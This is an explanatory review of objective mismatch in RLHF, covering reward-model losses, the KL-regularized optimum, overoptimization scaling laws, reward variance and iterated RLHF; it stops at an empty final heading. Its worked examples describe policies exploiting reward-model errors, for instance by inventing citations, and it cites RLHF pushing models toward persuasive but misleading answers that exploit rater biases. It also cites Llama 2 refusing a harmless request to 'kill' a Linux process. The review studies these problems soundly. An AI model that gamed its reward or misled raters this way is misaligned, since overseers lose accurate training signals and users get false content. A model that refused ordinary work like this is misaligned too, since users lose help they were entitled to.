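# Remedies for objective mismatch in RLHF: joint training, conservative objectives and uncertainty-aware reward models

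## The stages of RLHF and the mismatch between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear summary or a helpful tone. It was first used with simulated robots and Atari games, moved to language models around 2019 and became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

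Each stage of RLHF has its own measure of success. Developers judge the reward model (the model that predicts people's preferences) by how often it picks the preferred response in comparisons it has not seen. They judge the training of the policy (the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) by whether the reward model's score goes up. Users judge the finished product by whether it helps them. Doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on the next. Lambert and Calandra (2023) called this gap objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy: training the reward model and the policy together, making the policy's objective conservative, and estimating the uncertainty of the reward model's scores.

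### From comparisons to a policy

Most later work starts from the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT with about 40 contractors as labelers. First, the labelers wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point from which developers measure how far later training has moved the policy. Labelers then ranked the models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the final step, which used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifted the policy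 toward responses with higher scores. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting comparisons on the newest policy and fitting a new reward model to them. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from policies already trained with PPO. So the reward model was trained mostly on outputs from before PPO, then used to score outputs produced during it.

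The labels are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset of them, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, despite a deliberate effort to train the labelers, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. A "chosen" response is also only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

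To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice between two items. It gives each response a number r and sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimizing, on average over the dataset,

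L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. The loss equals log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The version printed in Lambert and Calandra swaps the two scores, so minimizing it would teach the model to score rejected responses higher.

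This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. It is also an average over the responses in the dataset, so a reward model can reach a low loss and still give inaccurate scores to responses unlike any that the labelers saw.

### The policy's objective and its optimum

The policy trains to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

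maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows large when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. The 2019 experiments had already shown the trade-off, with policies that moved further earning higher reward and writing less natural text.

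This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in an appendix. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), it can move inside the logarithm, which leaves log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so the derivation divides it by its sum, Z(x). What remains is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

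π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for B. They sum to 2.28, so the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. Its average score is 0.65 and its KL divergence is 0.47, so its objective is about 0.41. The objective is 0.20 for the reference policy and slightly lower for a policy that always answers B, because the divergence rises to 1.61. The optimal probability of B falls to 0.40 if β is 1 and rises above 0.999 if β is 0.1.

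Now suppose the reward model has the pair backwards, and careful human raters would put A one point above B. With β at 0.5, the score that developers watch during training climbs from 0.20 to 0.65, while the true reward (what the reward model is meant to approximate) falls from 0.80 to 0.35. The optimization has still worked perfectly, because the formula reweights the reference probabilities by whatever scores it receives. It treats a score backed by thousands of similar comparisons the same as one that is an extrapolation.

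In practice, training only approximates π*, because computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. PPO moves the policy toward π* in small steps using sampled responses. Direct preference optimization rearranges the formula for π* so that no separate reward model is needed.

### Where the term comes from

Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the phrase "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for a problem in control, before it was applied to language models. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent first learns a dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action taken. A controller then plans with those predictions. Developers fit the dynamics model only for accuracy, usually by maximizing the likelihood of the observed next states, but they use it to earn reward.

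To test whether more accurate models earn more reward, the researchers trained 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data spread over the full range of states, they found no clear trend. They then took one cartpole model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, while heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood, which is the measure used in training, slightly improved.

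The mismatch comes partly from the data. Engineers who model physical systems traditionally gather enough data to cover every state the system might enter, and a model that is accurate everywhere will serve any task. A learning agent gathers far less data, mostly along the paths it happens to take. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data near the best path, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing that path in advance. Roboticists still use the term "objective mismatch" in this sense. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies it to simulated humans, which existing metrics rate by how closely they resemble real behaviour, not by what a robot learns from training with them.

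RLHF reverses this arrangement. The reward is learned, and there are hardly any dynamics to learn, since one prompt and one response make up a whole episode and the response does not determine the next prompt. In cartpole, a bad dynamics model can be detected because the pole falls over and the reward drops. In RLHF, the reward model's own score is the reward, so a policy that exploits the model's errors appears to be improving. Lambert and Calandra note that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning do not carry over to RLHF because they rely on a true reward from the environment. Only a separate evaluation can reveal that the policy is exploiting the reward model, and that evaluation is also an imperfect measure of what users want.

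### Three links

With evaluation added, there are three components instead of two, and Lambert and Calandra locate mismatch in the links between each pair.

Overoptimization occurs in the link between reward model and policy, when training continues past the point where a higher reward-model score still brings a higher true reward. Developers of large models often make it worse by spending extra compute to find stable training runs in which the reward keeps rising, because this selects for a score that may no longer track true reward. Lambert and Calandra argue that a good reward model is one whose scores correlate with later evaluations, which is not necessarily the one that gives a policy high scores most easily. They regard this link as mainly an engineering problem and the most tractable of the three.

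The mismatch between reward model and evaluation arises because developers mostly test reward models by how often they agree with held-out preference labels. Accuracy on that test usually peaks between 60 and 75%, and in 2023 nobody knew how much higher it could go. The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured suggest that some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model can remove. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from the reward model's own error.

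In Lambert and Calandra's account, the link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, but it is the easiest to see, by plotting training reward against benchmark results and looking for where they diverge. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model for long research tasks, reports that a version that skipped supervised fine-tuning reached a higher training reward than the version that included it, but did worse on the final evaluations. The paper suggests one possible cause, that GPT-4.1-mini graded the training runs while different models graded the evaluations. Among runs from the same starting model, reward and evaluation results usually rose together. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, so the problem is not confined to reward models fitted to human preferences.

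*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments. One of its main examples of mismatch is the refusal of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a harmless request about stopping a program. In the 2026 textbook, however, Lambert writes that blaming the training method for such refusals is inaccurate. Deployment settings such as the system prompt and the developers' guidelines for choosing data also contributed, so odd behaviour in a finished chatbot is weak evidence about which link between the stages failed.

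The remedies that the paper proposed in 2023 amount to a research agenda:

- testing reward models for consistency, calibration and resistance to adversarial inputs, as well as for accuracy;
- new training methods for reward models, including ensembles (several reward models whose disagreement signals uncertainty) and the probabilistic losses already common in model-based reinforcement learning;
- better preference datasets, and studies of why the existing ones work;
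- use of the reward model's scores while generating text, through search or guided sampling;
- human evaluations that other groups can reproduce;
- optimization algorithms designed for language, in place of ones borrowed from control.

The paper also discusses retraining the reward model on user data after deployment, which lets developers correct mismatches as they appear but adds a second feedback loop to manage. According to the paper, direct preference optimization reduces the mismatch between the reward and the policy by tying them together, but choosing preference data and evaluating the model remain as hard as before.

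### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

To measure overoptimization, researchers need the true reward at many points during training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of humans. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score as they did so.

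They optimized with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-N, which draws N responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

The proxy score kept climbing under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

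- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly that gain erodes. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score reached there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near that point.

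The curves show averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. In one example, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter proxy selected from its answers. At N = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge". At N = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34, down from 0.48. At N = 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

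Larger proxies raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With the amount of data fixed, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of the coefficient a fitted every size and only b changed, shrinking as the proxy grew. More preference data had the same benefits, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no gain over one, while four times as many fresh comparisons helped a great deal. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

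Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given score, so equal divergence does not mean equal amounts of optimization under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, and the fraction of each proxy gain that carries over to the gold score equals the gold score's variance divided by the proxy score's variance. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, three quarters of the gain carries over. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make it fall.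 They attribute the fall mainly to policies producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found the relation to data size that Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log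 M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Raising K above log M brings no further gain, so the safe amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%.

In their experiments, the best gold score followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy on noiseless labels. But log M fitted that proxy almost as well, and only the results for the larger proxies distinguished between the two formulas. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates π*, but did not train a policy.

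As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the gold-reward-model method is limited because the same model supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation. The experiment isolates the link between reward model and policy, but it assumes that what labelers mark matches what people want. Real overoptimization also includes any difference between the two. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a human preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

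### Where the remedies act

All three families of remedy mainly address the link between reward model and policy. Joint training updates both, so that the reward model keeps up with the responses the policy now produces. When it includes new human labels on those responses, it also strengthens the link between reward model and evaluation, because raters judge the kind of text that users will see. Conservative objectives leave the reward model unchanged and alter what the policy optimizes, either by limiting how far the policy moves or by training it against a low estimate of its reward. Uncertainty-aware reward models flag scores that are based on little data, so that the policy gains less from optimizing for them. None of the three acts directly on the link between policy and evaluation. If labelers consistently reward something that users do not want, the reward model can be wrong even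 when it is up to date and its uncertainty is low, and a conservative objective will only slow the policy's movement toward that error.

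## Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons they have already collected. During policy training, the reward model scores new responses generated by the policy. High accuracy on the collected comparisons doesn't guarantee that the scores for these new responses will be right, or that they will differ enough from one another to change what the policy does.

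### Errors on rare responses

Suppose the reference policy invents a citation in one response out of 1,000. Careful raters would score such a response one point below an ordinary one. The reward model ranks ordinary responses correctly, but it scores the response with the invented citation four points above them because the preference data contain almost no invented citations. If both the raters and the reward model give ordinary responses a score of zero, the reward model's average error over the reference policy's responses is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points. Only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy compare an invented citation with an ordinary response, so the reward model is 99.8% accurate on such pairs and gets about two wrong in a test set of 1,000.

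The optimal policy weights each response by its reference probability times exp(r/β). With β at 0.5, invented citations get a weight of 0.001 × e⁸ ≈ 2.98, against 0.999 for everything else, so the optimal policy invents citations in 75% of its responses. The reward-model score rises from 0.004 to 3.0, while the true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.75. The reward model hasn't changed, but its average error is now 3.7 points because the average is taken over the optimal policy's responses instead of the reference policy's. Doubling β to 1 cuts the rate to 5%, which is still about 50 times the original rate.

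This change in the data that a model meets is called distribution shift. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that the error that matters is the one at the response that optimization selects, and that the average error on the preference data can be a poor guide to it. (They define error as true utility minus score and then describe the exploited responses as those with a large positive error. Under that definition it should be negative.)

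Best-of-N runs into the same problem as it samples more responses. The chance that a batch includes an invented citation rises from 1% with 10 responses to 63% with 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses errors on rare responses like these to prove a limit on the method. In general, its shortfall in true reward scales with the reward model's error to the power 2/3, so cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 cuts the shortfall only by a factor of 100.

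Experiments have found the predicted drop in accuracy. *D2PO* (2024) tracked how often a fixed reward model agreed with a gold reward on pairs of responses from the current policy. In most settings agreement fell during training, at some points to about 50%, which is chance. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that unfamiliar responses hurt a reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF because training changes the responses even when the prompts stay fixed.

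### Correct rankings with small gaps

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still teach the policy very little. Take a prompt with two possible responses, and let the policy give the better one with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the parameter that training adjusts. The expected score is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂. The slope of σ(θ) is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the expected score is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

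At p = 0.5, a score gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25 and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both reward models rank this pair correctly, but the policy starts out learning a hundred times more slowly from the one with the small gap. The KL penalty also limits how much the policy can eventually improve. If the reference policy is also at 0.5 and β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability 0.88 under the large gap and 0.505 under the small one, so even unlimited training with the small gap would barely change the policy.

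*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to policies that write text token by token. Its measure of spread is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. In the two-response case, this equals p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)², or 0.25 for the large gap and 0.000025 for the small one. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on their spacing and on which responses the policy is likely to give.

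Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows as V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. It holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because a small initial gradient alone could still grow quickly once training began.

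A second theorem compares two reward models. The first ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly equal scores. Training with it can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The second gives a high score to one good response and low scores to the rest, which it ranks almost entirely in the wrong order. With this model, the true reward rises within a time at most proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting probability of the good response. This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and both theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

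Accuracy still matters despite this result. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. They also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

Multiplying the scores by 100 would widen small gaps on a single prompt, but using one factor for all prompts does not help if the gaps are small on some and large on others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, rescales the scores for each prompt separately. It samples several responses, subtracts the mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Two responses with a gap of 0.01 then produce the same training signal as two with a gap of 1.

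Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can restore the speed of learning when the gap between rewards is small, but it enlarges random gaps as well as real ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division is sensible because it takes larger steps on prompts where the objective curves less, and proves faster convergence under mild assumptions. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the unavoidable noise in the normalized gradient estimate grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, and made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

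Near-ties also make the optimal policy sensitive to small changes in reward. With no penalty, changing the gap from +0.01 to −0.01 switches the optimum from always giving the first response to always giving the second. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps in general and proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. The KL penalty has the same effect in the two-response example, where the probability of the first response moves only from 0.505 to 0.495. However, this smoothing also makes the policy respond weakly to small gaps that are real.

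### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model. They fitted five reward models to preference data in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts had responses from the starting policy (on-policy data). The remaining prompts had UltraFeedback's responses, which other models had written. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but removes most of the spread on those prompts.

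Training on the perfectly accurate sixth model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Across the six models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on a fitted reward model raised the gold reward more than training on the gold model, because the gold model had a lower variance than any of the five fitted models. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and could fall.

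These correlations come from only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to have almost no signal on half the prompts. When they repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and gold reward fell to 0.41. It fell to 0.26 when they also fine-tuned the starting policy on the reward models' training data, which gave the reward models similar variances. The experiments show that low variance can hinder training, but not that variance predicts results well among ordinary reward models.

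Accuracy on other models' responses can also be misleading. The reward model trained without on-policy data agreed with the gold model on 76% of the UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of the pairs from the policy. The one trained entirely on on-policy data agreed with it on 63% and 66%, and had twice the reward variance. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have favoured the first reward model, which was worse for training.

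### Different starting policies need different reward models

Since reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues prove this with two good responses, A and B. One reward model gives a high score only to A, the other only to B. A starting policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model. It can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second, which gives nearly all of the policy's responses the same low score. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A. The two policies start with the same true reward, so initial quality does not explain the difference.

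To check this, they trained several language models against four public reward models, with rewards rescaled to a common range. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on RewardBench but produced the highest reward variance for every starting policy. The table compares RM-Gemma-2B with the reward model that led to the largest gain in gold reward.

| Starting policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Gain in the reward model's own score | Gain in gold reward |
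|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 64% | 0.474 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 74% | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 68% | 0.898 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.323 | 76% | 0.232 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.336 | 65% | 0.339 | 0.101 |

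RM-Gemma-2B gave the fastest rise in its own score each time, as the theory predicts, but less of that rise carried over to the gold reward. On Pythia-1B, 23% of the rise carried over, compared with 55% for GRM-Gemma-2-2B. High variance makes the policy change quickly, but accuracy determines whether the change is useful. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama but the worst for the instruction-tuned one, where the gain was 0.097.

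But the differences were often small. With GRPO as the training algorithm, the gains for the fine-tuned Llama ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, a difference within the variation between runs. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, they ranged from 0.091 to 0.099.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a larger effect when it tested its own benchmark. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The paper also used PPO to train a policy against 17 reward models. Among the reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, nearly all those above a moderate accuracy gave similar results. When the base model or the prompts differed, performance dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. This fits both the theorem and ordinary distribution shift, and the experiment does not separate the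 two.

Reward models with similar accuracy can even lead to opposite outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) used two language models with comparable scores on standard benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as reward models for the same policy. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

### When errors do no harm

The invented-citation example describes the optimal policy, and training may stop long before reaching it. The factor p(1 − p) slows the spread of a rare response, whether good or bad. With a score gap of 4, no penalty and a single parameter, the rate of invented citations takes about 250 units of training time to climb from 0.1% to 50%, and then about one more to reach 75%. Half of the 250 units pass before the rate doubles to 0.2%. A short run could therefore end before the error becomes common, and a longer run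 would give little warning before it does.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If two reward functions differ only on responses that are rare enough at the start of training, the policies trained on them stay close up to a given time. The condition becomes exponentially stricter as that time grows, so the guarantee applies far more readily to short training runs than to long ones.

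They also show that some errors help. In a softmax policy, policy gradient changes each response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the product is 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the best one. The mediocre response's logit therefore rises about 26 times as fast, and the policy can get stuck on that response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low reward would avoid this delay. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result in which the expected reward rises steadily while the best response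 becomes exponentially less likely relative to the second-best.

Shang and colleagues used this to design an accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses still score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Nobody yet has a test that takes little compute and reliably shows which reward model will train the better policy.

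### Three sources of reward error

A reward model's scores can be wrong because there was too little data, because the model cannot represent the preferences, or because raters missed what matters. Distribution shift then determines how much these errors degrade the policy.

A shortage of data is the simplest case, and all three families of remedy can address it. Joint training collects new comparisons on the policy's current responses, which would soon include invented citations and correct the reward model's score for them. A conservative objective keeps invented citations rare in the meantime. An uncertainty estimate could flag them, since separately trained reward models are likely to disagree about cases that barely appear in their training data.

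More data of the same kind does not fix a reward model that is too simple. The error bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) has one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another, the approximation error, that does not. Suppose the true reward rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. Fitted to responses of 50 to 150 words, it learns that longer is better, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a limited reward model combined with a shifting policy can keep RLHF from reaching the best policy, even with unlimited data and training.

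Coupling the two stages helps here because the reward model only has to be accurate on the policy's current responses. When the straight line is refitted to responses of 250 to 350 words, it slopes downward and moves the policy back toward 200. Ackermann and colleagues get a similar effect without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. However, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that coupling lets the policy shape the reward model's training data, and that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses. A conservative objective also limits the damage by keeping responses near the lengths where the line fits. Uncertainty estimates can miss the problem, because an ensemble of straight lines fitted to plenty of short responses will all give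 longer responses higher rewards.

Rater errors are the hardest to correct. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to estimate, because raters differ in values and expertise. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's. Raters can also all make the same mistake. Xu discusses experiments in which RLHF moved models from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones that exploited the raters' biases. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model more confident in the mistake, so none of the three remedies corrects it.

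## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

When a reward model lacks data on the policy's current responses, developers can use iterated RLHF. They train the policy for a while, ask people to compare its new responses, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have also tried updating the reward model during training without new ones. The errors these updates can correct depend on where their labels come from.

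### One round, step by step

A round of iterated RLHF has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask raters which response in each pair they prefer.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the reference policy or the last round's policy.

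In the invented-citation example, only about two in 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy compare an invented citation with an ordinary response. After overoptimization in the first round, the policy invents citations 75% of the time, and about 375 in 1,000 of its pairs make that comparison. Raters would choose the ordinary response in 73% of those, which is plenty of evidence for the true gap of one point. If the new reward model learns that gap and the policy restarts from the reference policy, with β still at 0.5, the optimal rate of invented citations drops to about 0.01%.

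The third step matters because the corrected policy hardly ever invents citations, so 1,000 new pairs from it would probably contain no examples of this. A reward model trained only on those pairs could repeat the original mistake. The starting point in the fifth step also matters. If developers continue from the policy that invents citations 75% of the time and measure the KL penalty from there, the optimal policy still invents them 29% of the time, even with the corrected reward model.

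Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed this procedure as "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists Stiennon and colleagues as earlier users of the same approach. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. A policy trained to score highly would produce responses in that range, so they added crowdworkers' comparisons of those responses to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies each time. They also worried that RLHF would make the policy's responses, and therefore the new data, less varied, so they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once.

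The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between responses from the early models, 70% between responses picked by best-of-N, and 67% between responses from the iterated policies. Better responses are harder to rank, so the reward model was less accurate on the newest data even after training on it.

To test whether the benefit came only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The second's was trained on the same number, split evenly among early, best-of-N and iterated data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment shows that the source of the comparisons matters even when their number is fixed, but not how much of the improvement came from the iterated data and how much from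 the best-of-N data.

Anthropic and Meta both ran such rounds about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Meta began Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a version that trains two policies in each round on all the data collected so far, to explore unfamiliar responses as well as repeat those that already score well.

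### What to keep between rounds

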